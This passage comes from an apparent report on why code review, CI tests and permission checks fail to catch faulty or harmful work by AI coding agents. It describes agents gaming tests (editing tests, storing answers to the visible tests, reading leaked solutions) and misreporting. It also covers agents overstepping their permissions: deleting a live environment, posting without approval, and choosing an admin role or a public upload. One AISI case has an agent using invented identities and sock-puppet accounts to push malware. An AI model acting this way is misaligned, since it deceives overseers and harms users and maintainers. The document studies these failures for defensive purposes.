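Most of them had made some effort. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To catch the fault, a participant had to suspect that refunds might be mishandled, then either test one and notice the wrong total or find the error in the code.

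The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got. In 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these attempts produced evidence that exposed the defect. Of those participants, 5 did not understand this evidence and another 4 recognized the defect but failed to fix it, which left 26 successes. Two more defects came to light in other ways.

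Most of the failures would therefore have passed a gate that checked for attention. Attention is also hard to record. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that took heart and breathing measurements, but none of these signals reliably separated successful attempts from failed ones. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect. If a gate required ten minutes with the change on screen, a busy reviewer could leave it open while doing something else.

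Experience and feedback seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, though both groups were small. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their confidence hardly changed afterwards, but the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they chose better tests and read the results better, not because they checked more often.

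A visible failure may also have made people briefly more watchful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is only suggestive, but it resembles the decline among Anthropic's testers. People become less watchful when nothing goes wrong, which is most of the time with a reliable agent.

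The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is better evidence of how a review fails than of how often reviews fail at work. The researchers planted the defects themselves, and the share that participants resolved ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The overall rate of 39% would have been quite different with other defects. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort.

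### A safeguard that disappeared from a Snowflake workflow

Changes that remove a protection are especially hard to review, because the reviewer can see the deleted lines in the pull request but may not see why they were there. In June 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, merged such a change into one of its public repositories. The change updated the automated jobs that connect the repository to Jira, its internal work tracker, and one of those jobs no longer handled text from outsiders safely. The flaw exposed a credential that could read Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug-bounty records.

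Wiz, a security company, found the flaw with an automated tool five days after the merge. GitHub's security scan had covered the final version of the change without flagging it (Wiz, 2026). Snowflake repaired the workflow the day Wiz reported the flaw and found no evidence of unauthorized access. Wiz concludes that "security intent can be lost" when nothing enforces the safer way of writing such code. GitHub had published guidance against the unsafe pattern in July 2025, a month before an engineer wrote the flawed lines, but such guidance helps only if a reviewer knows of it and recognizes the pattern.

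At first Wiz said that AI had written the flaw, because the merge listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as a co-author. That was a poor inference, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026), because GitHub had combined the pull request's edits into one commit and carried over every co-author, but Copilot had contributed to a different file. GitHub attributes the unsafe lines to a Snowflake engineer. Wiz corrected its post the same evening. Its chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, accepted that Copilot had not written the lines but maintained that GitHub's scanner had missed the flaw, according to ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* (2026).

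Wiz and GitHub still disagree about the review. Wiz's corrected post says that Copilot checked the change and cleared it, while GitHub says that Copilot Autofix never reviewed the faulty lines. The Next Web points out that only one company has the logs that could settle this. None of these accounts names a human approver or explains what a reviewer looked at, so it would be unfair to cite Snowflake as a case of a person who approved without reading. Someone may have read the change closely without knowing what the old lines were for.

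### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent put a human reviewer under far more pressure than any of the testers faced, and the reviewer refused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing how well agents could solve a hacking challenge, with internet access and with the developers' safeguards against use in cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 of 122 runs in which agents acted against real people and organizations without authorization. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project.

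The agent needed a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, to accept the change. Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces AISI's outline of the campaign. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented identities and left a fake message telling other AI agents that the change was already approved. When somebody publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it from one account. It then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first to thank the second for its "independent verification".

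In this case one agent had at least two accounts, whereas at Bashi AI a person and several agents had shared one. A gate that only counted endorsements from different accounts would have counted the one from the agent's second account. But an outsider who endorses a change still can't merge it. That decision remained with the maintainer, who, according to AISI, recognized the change as malicious and refused it.

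AISI does not say how the maintainer recognized it, but the most likely explanation is that people had examined the content. A member of the public who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment, and the public warning was about what the change contained. The maintainer may have read the code, relied on the warning, or both. Either way, a claim about the code that anyone could check seems to have counted for more than the number of accounts vouching for the code.

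The circumstances also favored a careful look. The maintainer was responsible for software that other people use, whereas Anthropic's testers were working on code that meant nothing to them. The request came from a stranger rather than from a tool that had behaved well through fifty earlier prompts that day. The episode lasted more than a day, so someone else had time to raise the alarm. A single refusal isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

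AISI says that in several of the cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It does not plan to rely on such refusals, and is now building tighter network controls into its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

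## Passing checks on changes that do not work

A passing test shows only that the tested behavior occurred on that revision, in that environment. The test runs the program on inputs that somebody chose and compares the results with those that somebody expected. Teams whose reviewers approve changes without reading them still have good reason to rely on CI checks instead, because automated tests are not subject to fatigue after many requests or to persuasion by an invented colleague.

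To conclude from a passing check that the program works, an engineer has to make further assumptions. One is that the result came from the version about to ship, which was false for the four changes that Bashi AI's log wrongly listed as green. Another is that production resembles the test machine, which often holds only a little made-up data. A third is that the program handles untested inputs the same way it handles tested ones. All three belong to E, Jackson's assumptions about the environment.

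Even a large set of tests can leave out a whole kind of behavior. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. A compiler turns the code people write into instructions a processor can run. This one passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs in the language C. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran it on 299 tests they had selected, and it passed 83.3%. Nearly all the failures involved faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only that correct programs produce correct output, so passing it gave no evidence that the compiler would reject faulty ones.

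### The permit gate at Zabriskie

Christopher Meiklejohn, a software developer, uses coding agents to build Zabriskie, an app where friends follow live concerts together and chat. The agents kept breaking rules he had put in their instruction files. Claude would save a rule after a mistake, ignore it, make the mistake again and save the rule again. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how he tried to replace written rules with a mechanical one.

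His new gate required a permit for every pull request. The permit was a file that stated the scope of the change, classified its risk and pointed to a second file, the proof, which contained concrete evidence such as passing tests. A CI check failed any pull request without a valid permit. He wanted the gate to slow the agents down and make them show that their changes worked.

He counts nine times that agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it. The table lists the ten rounds of work on the gate in the order he describes them, starting with the gate itself.

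| Round | What the round added | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CI check on permits | It failed pull requests without permits, but an agent that had read and acknowledged the rule still opened one without a permit. |
| 2 | A more explicit rule in the agents' instruction file | It was more text, which the next agent could ignore in the same way. |
| 3 | A script that blocked a push if the permit was missing | It ran only on copies of the repository where someone had installed it. |
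| 4 | An installer for the script | Somebody still had to choose to run the installer. |
| 5–7 | Patches after three more pull requests with missing or faulty permits | Each patch left a new gap. At one point the script examined the files on the agent's machine instead of the version it was pushing, so permits passed there and failed in CI. |
| 8 | A rule that stopped the other CI jobs once the permit check failed | It only saved the computing time spent on changes that could not merge. |
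| 9 | A script that regenerated the proof before each push and, after outdated proofs had reached CI, refused any push with unsaved changes | Regenerating the proof counted as an unsaved change, so the script blocked every push. |
| 10 | A version of the script that no longer rewrote the proof | Pushes worked again, but the gate still tested only the permit, the proof and the existing tests. |

Meiklejohn attributes the failures to three habits. He wrote rules as text, which did not change what the next agent did. He made tools optional, although an agent has no reason to install something that does not help it finish its task, and he patched earlier patches, which opened new holes. Claude wrote most of the repairs, each in a different session, and Meiklejohn approved them. He admits that he read them as if a sentence in a file could constrain the system.

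Nearly all this work went into making agents file permits, and eventually they did. Every pull request had a permit with a proof that pointed to passing tests. The gate was working as designed when it let through a change that took down the whole app.

On the evening of 14 April 2026, while fans were using the live chat during a concert by the band Goose, every page of Zabriskie went blank. The cause was a new animation of bursting hearts for comments that users marked as favorites. Its code sat in a component that wraps nearly every page. React, the library that draws the pages, requires a component to call the same number of certain functions, called hooks, each time it draws. This component stops early if its data are still loading, and the new code called two hooks after that point. When the data arrived, React therefore counted more hooks than before, raised an error and left the page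 blank.

The tests examined the page while it was loading. They found the expected elements and passed, but none checked whether the page showed an error once it had loaded. The change also had a correct permit, so it passed the gate even though it did not work.

To undo the change through the repository, Meiklejohn would have had to open another pull request and wait for the permit check and the CI run, and he did not have ten minutes to spare during a live show. He sensibly bypassed the gate by rolling back three deployments directly on Railway, the service that hosts the app. The gate treated restoring old code like adding new code, although a version that has already run in production carries much less risk. A separate rule letting a named person restore an earlier version at once would have kept the permit requirement for new changes without prolonging an outage.

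A later change moved the hooks above the early stop and made the tests fail whenever a page raises an error that the app doesn't handle. The tests can now catch the kind of error they missed with the hearts, but only on the pages they open. They would still miss a page that loads without error and shows the wrong concert.

### What retrying does to the value of a pass

The Zabriskie agents met a weak test without, as far as anyone knows, aiming at its weakness. A check loses more of its value when the author keeps working until it passes. Suppose that 90% of the changes an author proposes are sound, and that a check passes 98% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a change is sound once it has passed:

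P(sound | pass) = (0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.882 / 0.902 ≈ 97.8%

Now let the author retry after each failure, until 90% of the unsound changes pass as well. The 0.20 in the formula becomes 0.90:

P(sound | pass) = 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.090) = 0.882 / 0.972 ≈ 90.7%

Without any check, the owner could already be 90% confident that a change is sound. A pass used to raise that confidence by almost eight percentage points, and now it raises it by less than one. Among 1,000 proposed changes, the number of unsound ones that get through rises from 20 to 90, while the record shows only passes.

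The figures are made up, but a little persistence can raise 20% to about 90%. If each attempt at an unsound change has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An agent can make ten attempts in about an hour. With retries, most of the sound changes that failed by accident would also pass, but even if all of them did, the answer would rise only to 90.9%.

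Retrying a test after finding and fixing the fault is harmless, and is the point of testing. The calculation concerns retries that change the test result without fixing the fault. A gate that records only the final pass cannot distinguish the two kinds of retry. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that tests can verify whether a coding agent's patch passes, but not whether the agent produced it by legitimate engineering.

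Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Zhao and colleagues apply the law to software tests and give an unusually clear example.

Their benchmark consists of 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agent can see one set and run it any number of times. The other set, which the researchers keep hidden, combines the same features in more realistic ways without adding new requirements. In one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler, while a search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. One early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected a later version that contained only a table of stored answers to the visible tests and no compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none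 of the hidden ones.

Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often the agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled joining tables and grouping rows separately and failed when a query needed both. Zhao and colleagues count any such shortfall as "reward hacking", the usual term for earning a good score without doing the task. That stretches the term, since an agent can fall short without exploiting anything. But the difference hardly matters to the owner of a gate, because an incomplete database and a fake compiler both pass the checks.

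More attempts did not reliably close the shortfall. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with the benchmark, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents could measure the speed of each program by itself, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a full AI model. The agents kept making progress on their own measure, but the gap between the share of tasks that improved on that measure and the share that improved on the researchers' measure grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

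### How often agents pass tests without doing the task

Counting such cases usually means judging whether code is an honest attempt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. It took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. If the correct answer for some input was 4, the altered test might require 5, or require 4 on one line and 5 on the next. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to write code to fit it. Any pass therefore counted as cheating. For the tasks from real software projects, the researchers also confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

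GPT-5, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, passed 76% of the real-project tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, though the instructions forbade it. Others more often left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

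Small changes to the working conditions could greatly change how often agents cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one. On the real-project tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after failures. Averaged over the models, this raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. A gate that accepts only "pass" leaves an agent with a faulty test no honest way to finish. When agents could instead flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

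These models are now old, but newer ones did not do better on the same kind of task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass a task is to cheat. The models passed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. The same four cheated in at most 2% of cases on the EvilGenie benchmark. A cheating rate therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and in ordinary work an agent can often pass honestly.

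In their own test, Roth and colleagues used a more ordinary temptation. They left the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, as if someone had forgotten them, and logged every access. When given no warning, five agents opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs. These rates are a poor measure of dishonesty, because the note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the file and offered to redo the work without it.

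When told to avoid unintended solutions, four of the agents still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 60%. When explicitly told not to read the folder, three agents never opened the files, one did in 4.5% of runs, and Gemini did in 16%. The rates under the general warning are more telling because a team can rarely give the specific instruction, which requires already knowing about the leak.

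An agent may also behave differently once it knows the condition for passing the gate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Among agents set up as members of a team, with no such statement and no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. The statement only described the gate condition, and the instructions still prohibited cheating.

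Cheating also spread between agents that shared a record of each other's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record then cheated themselves. Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so capable agents do not inevitably cheat.

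The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, but the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little.

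The Gray Swan tracker counts more than cheating on tests, so it doesn't measure the share of passing checks that are worthless. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker does show that the same tests may protect two teams very differently if the teams use different agents. But it would not count an agent that builds an incomplete database in good faith, so even a score of zero would not rule out the failure that is more common in SpecBench.

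Evidence from everyday work is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 45 of which an AI classifier labels as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions went by without one, so they show only that users run into the problem. Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in cybersecurity evaluations, every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and the models did not consistently admit it when asked.

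### Hidden tests, broken code and production data

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests so that agents could not fit their code to them, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored performance on those tasks while preventing agents from weakening the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognized a test.

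A team can get most of both benefits by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another for the gate, as SpecBench does. The second set has to stay out of the retry loop. If the gate reports each failure and allows unlimited attempts, the agent gradually learns what the hidden tests check, and unsound changes start to pass more often again.

Hiding tests preserves their value as checks but doesn't make them more thorough. If the Zabriskie tests had been invisible to every agent, the page with the hearts would still have gone blank, because no test examined the loaded page properly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own hidden tests are finite and cannot certify that a program is correct. Showing the agent more demanding tests doesn't reliably help either. When the researchers added visible tests that combined several features, the shortfall on one database task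 fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25.

Engineers can find out what a set of tests misses by breaking the code on purpose. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. If a faulty copy passes, there is a gap in the tests. ImpossibleBench adapted this idea by altering the tests instead of the code. If someone at Zabriskie had deliberately made a loaded page crash, they would have seen the tests pass and known weeks earlier that the tests did not protect the page.

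The share of broken copies that pass is also an estimate of the 20% in the calculation, which determines how much evidence a pass provides. The estimate is only accurate if the artificial faults resemble real ones. It is also a poor guide to how often broken changes will pass when their author is trying to get them through. To estimate that, the owner needs an attacker. In an audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models looked for ways to pass the checks on 1,860 agent tasks without solving them, and succeeded on 22%. They could not see the checks' code, which is another reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

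A tool that checks tests by damaging existing lines of code cannot reveal that a rule was never implemented. Claude's C Compiler, for example, accepted a call with too many arguments because it did not enforce the rule against extra arguments. The tests could catch every damaged copy of the compiler and still miss that omission. Somebody has to compare the tests with the description of what the program should do and notice that a requirement is missing from the tests.

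Checks in production can catch faults that tests miss, because they use real browsers, real data and pages that have finished loading. A team can release a change to a few percent of its users, compare their error rates with everyone else's, and automatically restore the old version if the new one does worse. At Zabriskie, counting page errors among the first few users would probably have exposed the fault before it reached the rest, even if nobody had thought about hooks beforehand.

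The method exposes some users to the fault before the team detects it. It also depends on a fast rollback, which the permit gate did not allow, and it catches only faults that affect what the team measures. A blank page produces errors at once, but a shop that charges the wrong sales tax may produce none, and its sales figures may look normal for months. The team can add a check on the tax, but that check needs an independent source for the right amount, just as it would have before the release.

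Some changes cause damage before any measurement can help. Meiklejohn could restore an earlier version of his pages. But if an outsider had copied the credential that Snowflake's faulty workflow exposed, they would still have had it after the old workflow was restored.

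## Permitted actions that serve a purpose nobody authorised

If an outsider had copied the credential that Snowflake exposed, the servers would have accepted it. A server can check whether a credential is valid and what it allows, but it cannot detect why somebody is using it. The same limit applies to people and agents who hold their credentials legitimately. Every permission check is a small gate. Its condition is that the credential's scope includes the requested action, but its purpose is usually to let somebody do a particular job. An agent can meet the condition while doing something nobody wanted.

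### What goes into an access decision

Engineers still use much of the vocabulary that Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out. A principal is the entity that receives permissions, in practice usually an account. An access control list names the principals that may use a resource, such as a file. To decide on a request, the computer looks up a combination of three things:

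(principal, resource, action) → allow or deny

*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of that work, mentions an airline booking system in which a reservation agent can cancel the booking of anyone whose name he can supply. The agent can use this to cancel for a passenger who phones and asks him to, but he can also type in a stranger's name to free a seat on a full flight for his brother. The system will cancel either booking because he supplied the passenger's name.

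Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a modern version of such a system for AI agents. They object that current agents get either all of an application or none of it, so a user who wants help with one calendar entry has to hand over the whole calendar. An AC4A permission pairs a set of resources with an action, for example June 2026 with "read". When the agent calls an application, a function written by the application's developers works out which resources the call needs, and for which actions. AC4A subtracts from these whatever the agent's permissions cover, and allows the call if nothing remains. In set notation, the call goes ahead if, for every action *a* that it involves,

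N(a) ⊆ G(a)

where N(a) is the set of resources the call needs for that action and G(a) is the set that the agent's permissions cover. In one demonstration, an agent with read access to June 2026 could look up its user's free time in June. AC4A blocked it from looking up July, because July was not in G(read), and from adding an event on 29 June, because G(create) was empty.

No term in the formula represents the agent's reason for access. An agent may read the user's calendar for June to find a free afternoon or to learn when the user's house will be empty, and N and G are the same in both cases. AC4A treats accidental and malicious overreach identically, and Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that it "cannot ensure that the *correct* action is performed", only that the agent stays within its permissions.

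The test also detects when G is too small but not when it is too large. An agent with too little access gets an error at once, and AC4A's dashboard then shows the user which permission was missing. An agent with too much access works normally until it uses the excess, so somebody has to compare its permissions with the work to find the excess beforehand.

The standard safeguard is the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's formulation, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job.

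### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used. It wrote these statistics to a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a license to write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory.

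One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The rest followed automatically:

1. The compiler asked the operating system to open the named file for writing.
2. The operating system found that the file was in SYSX and that the compiler had a license for SYSX.
3. It opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the bills.

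The operating system applied its rule correctly, because the gate required a license to write in SYSX and the compiler had one. The license was meant to let the compiler keep statistics, but it also let the compiler destroy records that the customer had no right to touch. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler needed the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the license to write the statistics, but it had "no way of expressing these intents". A program in this position is now called a confused deputy.

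Hardy considers the obvious repairs and explains why each was inadequate. The compiler could not refuse to write in other people's directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A ban on writing to the billing file would have protected only that file, and Tymshare would have had to extend the ban to every sensitive file it added later. The company did add a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, which would have stopped the request that overwrote the billing file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rule for opening a file grew to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

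Hardy's own solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a resource and authorize the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would supply a ticket for the output file instead of its name. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. This settles whose authority the compiler uses for each file, but not whether the customer has chosen the right file. A billing clerk who held a ticket for the billing file could still supply it by mistake.

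A coding agent is often in the compiler's position. It works with its user's credentials while reading web pages, files and messages from other people, any of which may contain instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. Neither setup had a permission check to stop the attacks, so the difference must come largely from how well the models recognized instructions they should not follow.

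### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 an agent caused damage using permissions from a single source. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

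In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same one. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorization before it acts. Neither account establishes whether that default was on.

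The two versions conflict less than the public quarrel suggests. In both, the permission to delete the environment was valid and the check that allowed the deletion worked, but the deletion defeated the engineers' purpose, which was to have a working system. If Amazon is right, the role also allowed more than whoever set it up intended.

The dispute is about which missing safeguard to blame. Amazon blames the role, and a narrower one would have stopped the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which made the outage foreseeable. Both explanations can be true. Amazon is also right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do so. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI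 tools, but gave no figures in its statement to support this.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. A second reviewer guards against a person's mistakes as much as an agent's, so the change is consistent with simple user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. The new rule does show that Amazon thought more needed fixing than one badly configured role. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, meant to give them a chance to judge whether the access is needed. How much judgment Amazon's rule adds depends on the reviewer, and The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

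The dispute over AI's part in Amazon's outages continued into 2026. The Financial Times had reported a second incident, involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that in March internal documents about later outages originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. It said its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have", again blaming limits that were too loose.

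### A wrong answer on a Meta forum

An agent can also do harm through somebody else's permissions. In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report, reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026) that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours other employees could see company and user data they were not authorized to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, which The Verge describes as its second-highest severity level and Information Age as its highest.

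The published accounts describe no broken permission check, but in each case the permission did not serve its purpose. The forum accepted the agent's post, so the agent must have had permission to post, but the engineer had asked only for an analysis and had not agreed to share it. The employee who followed the advice had permission to make the change, presumably to solve the technical problem, but the change exposed data. During those two hours, anyone who opened the data would also have passed the access check, because the system's records now allowed it.

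It is unclear from the accounts whether the tool had an approval step or the engineer only expected the agent to ask before posting. It is also unclear whether there was a gate to bypass in the February change to Grok.

Meta said in its defense that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that a notice identified it as a bot. It added that the incident would not have happened if the employee had known better or made other checks. The Verge answers that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified causes, so the wrong answer alone may not have been enough to expose the data. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

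Meta has a point, because the agent's own permissions did not cover the data. Banning the agent from posting would have stopped it from putting this answer on the forum, but the engineer might have read the answer, believed it and posted it themselves. Like Hardy's compiler, the employee used their own authority to carry out a suggestion from a source that lacked that authority. Unlike the compiler, which had no way to question the file name, the employee could have asked what the change would do.

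### Three actions that a classifier stopped at Anthropic

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that its auto-mode classifier blocked in its own staff's sessions. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

That role is adequate under AC4A's formula. The recipient needs to read the bills, and an administrator can read everything, so N(read) lies well inside G(read). The recipient would have opened the bills without an error, and a test of the new access would have passed. The recipient could also have deleted the account's servers. The classifier caught the mistake because it compared the role with the request, which an ordinary permission check does not take as an input.

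In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude fell back to publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site. A rule about destinations can handle this case, and the classifier now checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Anthropic observes that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. But knowing the destination isn't always enough to tell which it is, since many teams publish some of their work on public sites and keep the rest private.

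The remaining example concerns scale. In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a server cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Engineers routinely stop processes and delete finished jobs, but these jobs were still running.

Anthropic describes each example in only a couple of sentences and does not say what permissions the sessions had, so some of the actions might have failed even without the classifier. The classifier also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, tested it with synthetic examples designed to find its weaknesses. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

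### Coarse scopes and steps that add up

The gap arises partly because people define permission scopes before they know the tasks. A calendar's developers have to choose units such as days or months, while a task may concern a single meeting. If an agent needs the events from 1 January to 15 February 2026 and the developers round the request up to two whole months, the user must grant access to 59 days for a task that needs 46. A spending limit is even harder to express in Sharma and Grossman's system. To let an agent check out only when the total is under $200, developers would have to treat such purchases as a separate kind of resource.

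A broad permission can also cover things that did not exist when it was granted. If a calendar application adds a record of working hours under each day, AC4A's existing permissions for that day cover the new record automatically. This keeps old permissions working, but the user never decided to share the working hours. Hardy noticed a similar problem with the compiler, whose code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the license.

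Coding agents often work with much coarser scopes. Many Claude Code users, for example, have written broad rules that allow commands in advance. Most of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which permits the agent to run any program written in Python. Claude Code's auto mode does not apply such rules.

Finer scopes take more effort and can add to approval fatigue. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that suitable permissions also differ between users. A rule that allows an agent to send passport details only to recognized airlines will frustrate a user who books through a small specialist agency, and will expose the details of a user who never wants to share them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents, and none fully achieved all three of the qualities they looked for: little work for the user, formally precise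 rules and predictable enforcement.

The gap also arises because an ordinary check judges one request at a time. If a rule allows purchases under $200, an agent can spend $1,500 by making ten permitted purchases of $150 each. A running total would prevent this, but other combinations are harder to foresee. An agent may need to read internal reports for one task and post on a public site for another, and together these permissions allow it to leak the reports. Permitted information can also reveal forbidden information. Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that can see only this week's calendar but learns about next week from an event marked "weekly". Formal rules can cover whole sequences of actions, but somebody has to describe the forbidden result in advance.

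### How far least privilege reaches

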